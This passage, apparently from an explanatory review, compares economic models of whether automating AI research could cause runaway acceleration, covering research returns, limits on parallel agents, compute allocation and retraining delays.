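| AI labor, in human researchers | Output if AI can do half the tasks | Output if AI can do 90% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 4,300 | 11,000 |
| 100,000 | 5,500 | 68,000 |
| Unlimited | 5,900 | 367,000 |

If AI can do half the tasks, going from 10,000 to 100,000 AI researchers raises output by only 27%, because 1,000 people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the same increase raises output about sixfold. But greater capability doesn't help a company with only 1,000 AI researchers, because it spreads the same AI labor over more tasks.

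Two limits explain the pattern. Output can't exceed H + X, the total labor available. It also can't exceed

H/(1 − u)^(1/(1−σ))

which is what the company could produce with unlimited AI labor. Efficiency raises the first limit, and capability raises the second.

Progress keeps accelerating only if both limits rise quickly enough. Tadepalli calculates a separate return for each, and both have to be above 1. The efficiency returns are the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and the capability returns are the number of times the limit set by human-only tasks doubles for the same increase in effort. If capability returns are too low, research eventually has to wait for people to do the remaining tasks. If efficiency returns are too low, there are eventually too few AI researchers to keep up as improvements get harder to find.

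### Measuring the two returns

Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns at 1.07 by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of staff at leading AI companies. Efficiency grows at a continuous annual rate of 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at 0.86, or about 2.4-fold a year.

The efficiency rate is a weighted average of four estimates. Half the weight goes to the falling cost of running open models at a fixed score on graduate-level science questions, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Two estimates of training efficiency, for language models and image recognition, give similar rates. The fourth is about a tenth as large because it leaves out improvements that help mainly in larger training runs. The highest estimate alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36, and the lowest alone would give 0.10. The lowest matters because a loop on fixed hardware could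 not rely on ever larger training runs, although researchers might still find new methods that suit that hardware.

Nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. If working hours in AI research divide between short and long tasks as they do in METR's task set, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before.

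Software accounts for an estimated 46% of the growth in the time horizon, and larger training runs account for the rest. Software alone reduces the share of work that needs people by about two-thirds a year. This gives capability returns of 3.45, so each doubling of cumulative research raises the limit set by human-only tasks about 11-fold. The same doubling raises efficiency only 2.1-fold.

The capability figure depends on a small sample. Only 15 of METR's 96 tasks with measured times take longer than four hours, and none takes longer than 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli fits the pattern to tasks above one hour instead of four, each doubling of the time horizon automates much less work, and the capability returns fall to about 1.4, which is still enough for acceleration.

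To combine the uncertainties, Tadepalli drew 200,000 sets of input values from a range for each input. The capability return was above 1 in 85% of the draws, the efficiency return in 56%, and both in 49%. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, since the ranges only represent the published evidence.

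The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. When the draws were ranked by this rate, sustained acceleration occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth and none of the slowest fifth. In the baseline case, reducing the efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough to prevent sustained acceleration.

Tadepalli compares the 1.07 with Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, but the 1.2 includes the credit for capability. Their closest equivalent to the 1.07 is the range for running costs alone, which is 1 to 2, or 0.4 to 0.8 after the reductions for fixed hardware. If those reductions are right, Tadepalli's efficiency condition would probably fail.

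The model also partly retains the assumption that Tadepalli criticizes. It treats doing the same task better as a gain in efficiency, so within a task, many mediocre attempts can still replace one excellent attempt. An AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as a more efficient worker on that task. The model therefore leaves out acceleration from superhuman research judgment, which Kokotajlo and Lifland expect to produce some of the largest gains. It also omits compute for experiments and never reaches full automation, because people always do some of the work.

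### A tenfold speed-up in 18 months

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calculates that progress would be ten times as fast about a year and a half after AIs took over all AI research, if the returns to research stayed at their estimated level and nothing else slowed progress. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They also include Eth and Davidson, so the paper is not independent of the earlier work on r.

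In the notation used for Davidson and Houlden's model, the equation is

dS/dt ∝ L^λ × S^(1−β)

with L again proportional to S. There is no separate term for experiments, so λ does the job of p. Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three areas of AI research. The growth rate is then proportional to S^0.39, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the last.

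The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the time better software now takes to double training efficiency. Nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, AI would progress as much in about five weeks as it now does in a year. If no limit intervened, infinitely many doublings would occur within 4.5/(1 − 2^−0.39) = 19 months of the start. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that such equations break down at the extreme, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited.

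In this calculation, r is 1.40/1.01 = 1.39, almost the same as Davidson and Houlden's starting value of 1.4. The difference in speed comes from the returns to research labor. With λ at 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, compared with 1.23 times when p is 0.3. A λ of 1.40 therefore implies increasing returns to research labor, whereas Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the reasons to expect diminishing returns.

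A large jump in the number of copies shows the problem. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while leading companies employ thousands. With a λ of 1.40, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, and software would double every 12 minutes. Progress would be 8 times as fast with a p of 0.3. The paper's calculation doesn't produce this result because it starts at today's pace, without an initial jump. But it still uses the same λ throughout, while the AI workforce grows 512-fold over the nine doublings.

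The historical data barely constrain λ by itself. When research effort and software both grow steadily, the data can be used to estimate the ratio of λ to β but not the size of either, because many pairs of values fit equally well. Davidson and Houlden likewise treat r as the quantity with the best evidence. The timing in the paper still depends heavily on the exponent on labor. Lowering it from 1.40 to 0.3 while keeping the ratio at 1.39 would lengthen the tenfold speed-up from a year and a half to about six years.

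The ratio r is also uncertain, and its 90% intervals extend below 1 for two of the three areas of research. Chan and colleagues note that researchers and compute grew together in the historical data, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from compute. If so, r would be lower on fixed hardware.

Chan and colleagues treat capability more cautiously than Davidson and Houlden do. They count a doubling of training efficiency as one doubling of researchers instead of two, and call even this assumption potentially questionable. Counting it as two would raise r from 1.39 to about 2.8. They add that if mediocre researchers can't replace a genius, better models would add more to research than they assume.

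### When better AI pays for more chips

On fixed hardware, a developer can run more copies of a model only by reducing the compute each one uses. In a growing economy, AI can also help design better chips and earn the money to buy them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both effects. Extra copies then become part of the feedback loop, as in the economy of AI-made chips, because their output pays for chips to run more copies.

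The authors' January draft, *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), gives a condition for growth to become explosive:

f_Y + f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/(α × β_A) > 1

Each f is the share of tasks AI has taken over in one part of the economy. The subscripts stand for production of goods and services (Y), software research (S), chip research (H) and all other research (A). Each β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find in one kind of research, and α now stands for labor's share of the economy's output, about 0.6.

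The draft puts β at about 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for research in general. Automating a given share of chip research therefore counts five times as much as automating the same share of software research. The value for chips is consistent with Forethought's report that the cost of computing on GPUs has halved about five times for each doubling of cumulative research spending.

With these values, the condition is met if AI takes over about 13% of tasks in every part of the economy. Davidson and colleagues' column *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives the same threshold. Automating all software research and nothing else brings the total to exactly 1, the break-even point. Also automating 5% of tasks everywhere else raises it to about 1.33. In their simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, this combination produces infinite growth within six years.

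The 13% threshold is so low because Davidson and colleagues assume that enough progress on some tasks can make up for a lack of progress on others, which is equivalent to setting σ to 1 in Tadepalli's model. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61, automating 13% of research tasks could never raise research output by more than 43%, however many copies did the work. Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important, but find that growth can still become explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. They also note that an economy only just above the threshold could take many decades to reach explosive growth.

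## Limits on parallel research and on retraining

In most growth models of AI research, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor. With a parallel-labor exponent of 0.3, research becomes 1.23 times as fast whether a company goes from 100 researchers to 200 or from 100 million to 200 million. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this can't be true of very large workforces, because only so many researchers can work usefully at once. Training better models avoids that limit, but each new model takes months to train. Training models and running more copies also both use chips that researchers need for experiments.

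### How many researchers can work at once

Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, starts from a difference between making goods and finding ideas. A manufacturer with twice as many workers, machines and buildings can make at least twice as many goods by doing everything twice. But two research teams that do the same work achieve little more than one, because a second copy of a blueprint is no use. Extra researchers speed up progress only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results.

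The standard models usually include diminishing returns to extra researchers, but they still imply that a large enough team could advance technology as quickly as anyone wanted. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory whose managers want to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do that in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

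Trammell uses the term "parallelization technology" for whatever helps researchers divide, coordinate and combine their work. An accurate simulator of the production line is one example, because engineers could test many changes on it at once. Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents is another. In Trammell's model, effective research effort equals the research inputs available or the inputs that current parallelization technology can use, whichever is smaller.

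Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit. Automation could reverse this. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if the AIs were good enough. The group that solved the Navier–Stokes problem had about 10,000 agents, or 0.05% of that number.

The outcome then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly than that, but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, progress still explodes but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once, but the rate doesn't keep rising.

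The central values in Davidson and Houlden's model make r 1.2. Each doubling of software doubles the AI workforce. At that value of r, once the workforce has reached the limit on parallel work, progress accelerates only if each doubling of software also raises that limit by more than 78%. A rise of exactly 78% gives steady exponential growth, and with a smaller rise progress slows down. If r were 2.5, a rise above 32% would be enough for progress to accelerate. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

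Parallel research is limited partly because some experiments have steps that must happen in order. In a training run, for example, each adjustment to the weights starts from the last. More chips allow more experiments at once, but shortening each one takes better technology, such as faster chips. A developer also can't avoid the wait by trying every possible model at once. Even if each weight in a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models.

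Coordination also limits parallel research. A million AI researchers have to plan work that doesn't overlap, learn from one another's results and merge their work. This should be easier for AIs than for people, because a new copy can start with the same weights and context as the others and read their code and experiment logs without years of education. Trammell expects that switching from human to AI researchers could greatly raise the number who can work together, but only once. A workforce that keeps growing fast could still reach the new limit.

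Trammell treats smarter AIs as a separate way to speed up research. This matters when a developer decides how to use its chips, because once the research can't absorb any more copies, another copy adds nothing, while a better model improves all the copies already at work. Copies of today's models also share the same biases, which could slow their research. Trammell's example is quantum mechanics, where Einstein and Bohr together may have made faster progress than 100 copies of Einstein would have. Trammell expects, however, that developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

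The distinction also limits how far Trammell's argument applies to existing forecasts. Davidson and Houlden express gains in capability as an equivalent number of copies, but a limit on parallel work doesn't apply to the part of the workforce that represents those gains. The limit should slow the loop less when more of each software improvement goes into capability.

Tom Davidson argued in an earlier discussion that a severe penalty on parallel work makes fast thinking more valuable, because a developer can run fewer copies at higher speed when research is hard to divide among many. He also argued that part of the penalty in human data arises because a growing field takes on less able people, whereas copies of a model don't get worse as their number rises. He acknowledged that the penalty in his own forecasts might still be too small.

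Running fewer, faster copies makes coordination easier more than it speeds up experiments. A team of 1,000 fast AIs exchanges fewer messages than a team of 30,000 slow ones, but it waits just as long for a training run to finish. The speed of a single copy is also limited, because spreading a model over more chips adds communication delays.

Trammell says that researchers have barely studied how quickly parallelization technology improves. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. The tests would show when extra agents start to duplicate work, and how much difference better coordination tools make. Researchers could also study past improvements to NanoGPT. A large group could have found these all at once if they are independent of one another,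 but probably not if each builds on the last.

### Logarithmic returns and a billion agents

Naam reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about running more copies, based on experiments with groups of agents. He distinguishes several kinds of diminishing returns. Under a power law, each doubling of agents multiplies output by the same factor. Doubling output takes 4 times as many agents if the exponent is 0.5, 32 times as many if it is 0.2, and 1,024 times as many if it is 0.1. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of agents adds the same amount of output, so the percentage gain shrinks with each doubling.

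The table compares the speed of research, relative to one agent, under these assumptions. In the logarithmic column, the first doubling gives the same 23% gain as in the column before it.

| Agents | Power law, exponent 1.40 (Chan and colleagues) | Power law, exponent 0.3 (Davidson and Houlden) | Logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 630 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 1 million | 250 million | 63 | 5.6 |
| 1 billion | 4 trillion | 500 | 7.9 |

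Naam argues that logarithmic returns are too weak for a runaway loop if each doubling of software takes a fixed percentage more research than the last. In Davidson and Houlden's central case, each doubling of software makes further improvements harder to find, which slows progress by 16%. The labor added by that doubling must speed research up by at least 19% to compensate. Doubling the number of copies always speeds research up by 23% under their power law, but going from 1 million agents to 2 million speeds it up by only 4% under the logarithmic curve, so progress slows.

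The logic is sound, but the experiments don't show that returns to research speed are logarithmic. Most of them measure how many problems a group solves or how many tests it passes, while the growth models depend on speed. When Zhan and colleagues' agents rebuilt the document converter pandoc, the gains in final score were weaker than logarithmic, but 128 agents passed 30% of the tests about three times as fast as 8 did. Sixteen times the agents for three times the speed corresponds to a power law with an exponent of about 0.4, slightly higher than the 0.3 in Davidson and Houlden's model. However, this result covers only one threshold on one program, and the agents were copying software that already existed.

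Scores also flatten because groups solve the easy problems first. The growth models account for this with a separate parameter for improvements becoming harder to find, so using a flattening score to measure returns to extra agents would count the same difficulty twice. Trammell warns that experiments have to separate the two effects, and most of the ones Naam relies on don't.

Another problem is the size of the extrapolation. The largest controlled experiment had 1,024 agents, and a billion is about a million times as many. At 100 agents, the power law with an exponent of 0.3 and the logarithmic curve differ by less than a factor of two, so small experiments can't easily tell them apart. The power laws have the same problem, since nobody has tested them at a million agents either. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that economists have checked such equations only against growth of a few percent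 a year.

Naam says he wishes there were more data and expects to revise his conclusions. He also thinks a self-sustaining loop would need repeated conceptual breakthroughs, which copies of today's models seem unlikely to produce, however many there are. Noah Smith, who republished Naam's essay, was unsure how much the limits on groups matter while the underlying models keep improving steadily.

Naam tentatively estimates that the software feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Trammell co-wrote, puts the loop much closer to sustaining itself. In its calibration, progress keeps accelerating by itself only if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. A rough calculation from engineers' reported gains gives about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents,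 and according to the paper, that figure is rising.

Naam also notes that OpenAI's token use per researcher rose 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose only 1.6-fold. Taken as a power law, this gives an exponent of about 0.1. However, agents need chips to run experiments, so the low exponent may reflect a shortage of compute as much as any weakness of large groups.

### Three uses for the same chips

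A developer's chips can run AI researchers, test their ideas or train the next model. The growth models mostly leave out this choice. Davidson and Houlden keep the compute for experiments fixed, and their extra copies come from more efficient software, so running them takes no chips from other uses. Tadepalli models only the inference compute that runs AI researchers, and leaves the division among all three uses to future work.

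Davidson and Houlden's equations can still quantify the trade-off between running copies and running experiments. In their central case, the pace of research grows with the number of AI researchers to the power of 0.3 and with the compute for experiments to the same power. Suppose a developer uses a quarter of its research chips for copies and the rest for experiments. Moving to an even split doubles the copies and cuts experiments by a third, which speeds up research by 9%. Doubling the copies without cutting experiments would speed it up by 23%. Going from an even split to three-quarters for copies slows research by 8%. A new training run takes chips from both uses until it finishes.

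Most of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments in 2024, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* found no published figures for the share of any developer's research budget that goes to running AI researchers. The paper shows that if a company spends its budget efficiently, increasing an input by 1% raises research effort by 1% times that input's share of spending. Doubling the number of AI researchers would then raise research effort by 7% if they took up a tenth of the budget, and by 41% if they took up half.

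More labor could reduce the need for experiments if researchers designed them more carefully or tested ideas at a smaller scale. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for signs of this in the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to staff over that period. If companies can easily replace one with the other, compute per employee should have risen by a larger percentage than the cost of staff relative to computing.

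The ratio between those two percentage changes is the elasticity of substitution. If it is above 1, extra labor can keep raising research output even when compute is fixed, but if it is below 1, output eventually levels off. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, which makes labor and compute good substitutes. When they allowed for the possibility that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest models, and that these experiments need more compute as the models grow, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more experiments.

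If the formula gives labor and compute equal weight, a hundredfold increase in AI labor with no extra compute raises research effort about 35-fold at an elasticity of 2.58, but has no effect at an elasticity of zero. Whitfill and Wu conclude that an explosion driven by software alone is plausible at the higher elasticity. At zero, it would require new ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, which they consider fairly implausible.

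The data, only 27 observations that each cover one company in one year, don't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. That assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which both co-wrote, calls the findings inconclusive. It suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, or at least asking managers how much faster their work would go with twice as much of each.

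Interviews for *AI 2027* provide a little more evidence. According to Davidson and Houlden, AI researchers expected to make progress 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute. Davidson and Houlden's central case is a 50% slowdown. Compute therefore matters a great deal, but the researchers expected progress to fall by proportionally less than compute. Their answers are weak evidence about a company with a hundred times as much labor as today.

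Better algorithms don't automatically remove the bottleneck. They reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also let a developer train a more capable model on the same chips, and testing ideas at that level takes as large a share of the hardware as before. Learning more from small experiments would help. If researchers could predict full-scale results from tests a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage like this would not change whether progress explodes, but one that kept growing could. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and think further research could plausibly improve this.

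A better model may have an advantage over more copies when there are too few chips to run every proposed experiment. Extra copies would only add proposals, while a model with better judgment could choose experiments that are more likely to succeed and learn more from each. Almost no data exist on how much better judgment would speed up research.

### The time a new model takes

A copy can start work as soon as there are chips for it, but training a leading model can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In the earlier example, a developer doubled its cluster and could either double its copies or spend 100 days training a new model with twice the compute. Suppose the exchange rate c is 1 and the old cluster's output was one unit a day. Running twice as many copies gives two units a day from the start. Training the new model gives nothing for 100 days and then four units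 a day, so its total output takes another 100 days to catch up. Catching up takes about 240 days after training ends if c is 0.5, and about 33 days if c is 2.

If progress accelerates, each model becomes outdated sooner, which leaves less time to benefit from the compute used to train it. At the tenfold speed-up that Chan and colleagues calculate, as much progress would happen during a three-month training run as happens in two and a half years at today's pace.

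Developers can shorten training runs by giving up some of the gain in capability. If researchers make training four times as efficient, a developer can train a model with four times the effective compute in the same time, or a model like the current one in a quarter of the time. It can also split the gain and train a model with twice the effective compute in half the time.

Davidson and Houlden added this choice to their model by assuming that training time has to halve whenever the pace of software progress doubles. If the pace would otherwise double after five doublings of software, it now doubles after six, because the developer uses one to make training faster. More generally, N doublings become N + 1. Progress accelerates less sharply, but it still accelerates if it would have otherwise, because N + 1 is finite whenever N is.

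The adjustment barely changed the forecasts. The chance of compressing at least three years of AI progress into one was 57% with retraining and 56% without. For ten years, it was 19% with retraining and 17% without. Retraining doesn't always make forecast progress slower, because when progress slows, the developer can allow longer runs, which softens the slowdown.

Retraining matters more in faster scenarios. In Chan and colleagues' calculation, the pace doubles after only about 2.6 doublings of software, so one extra doubling adds a lot. If the same rule is applied to their figures, a tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months instead of about 17.

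The rule assumes that developers can always turn efficiency into shorter runs. They can also avoid some full training runs by repeatedly improving an existing model through further reinforcement learning or better tools. Chan and colleagues say that it is unclear how far either approach can go and that there is no direct evidence on how much slow processes would hold research back.

Training also requires data, while running extra copies of an existing model does not. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that, after 2028, text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. Developers already get around this limit in mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked quickly, by using reinforcement learning. AI research also allows quick tests, but in fields such as biology, checking an answer may require slow and expensive real-world experiments.

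### Friction in the loop

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects many such obstacles to add up. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) argues that recursive self-improvement requires AIs to keep improving their successors, each improvement to be larger than the last, and the process to continue without losing efficiency. He expects friction to undermine all three conditions. He predicts that AI will become central to building AI, but that progress will be closer to linear than exponential, and that adding compute and agents will bring more repetition and waste.

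Lambert draws on Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea of a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. Leading models are already extremely complicated to build, and Lambert expects them to become more so. He also applies Amdahl's law, a rule about parallel computing, to groups of agents. If a tenth of a project must be done in sequence, 100 agents can finish it at most 9.2 times as fast as one, and a billion agents at most 10 times as fast.

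Lambert's most specific objection is about the kind of research that AIs can automate. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a lower error doesn't always make a model more useful. The best researchers get many ideas to work together. He estimates that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training is in gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things.

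*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a similar problem mathematically. Suppose training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and improving it further can never make training more than twice as efficient. Progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, unless AI also learns to improve the other process. The paper predicts that AI will help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making inference faster, and least where it takes many, such as designing new model architectures.

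Running more copies of the same model would not end such a stall if none of them could improve the second process, though a more capable model might. Lambert doubts that this will happen easily, because a model that gets better at particular tasks doesn't necessarily get better at designing experiments or building its successor.

One reply is that progress can accelerate despite friction. Davidson and Houlden's model already includes duplicated work, scarce compute for experiments and improvements that become harder to find. Acceleration requires the gains from better AI to outweigh these losses, so Lambert's third condition is stricter than the growth models require. The complexity brake is also a reason to expect a lower r, but it does not show that r is below 1.

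Some of these difficulties may also shrink as models improve. Developers could turn more research into tasks that a computer can easily check, and better models could become better at dividing work. Chan and colleagues examined diminishing returns, scarce compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs. They concluded that automated research could overcome all of these obstacles, but called the evidence mixed and partly indirect. They also judged that AI's productivity gains were not yet large enough for an explosion.

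In March 2026, Lambert forecast nearly linear progress. That October, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If the estimate is right, it is evidence against linear progress, but a single jump to a faster pace would also fit the data. Lambert also expected a year or more of rapid progress before the friction became obvious.
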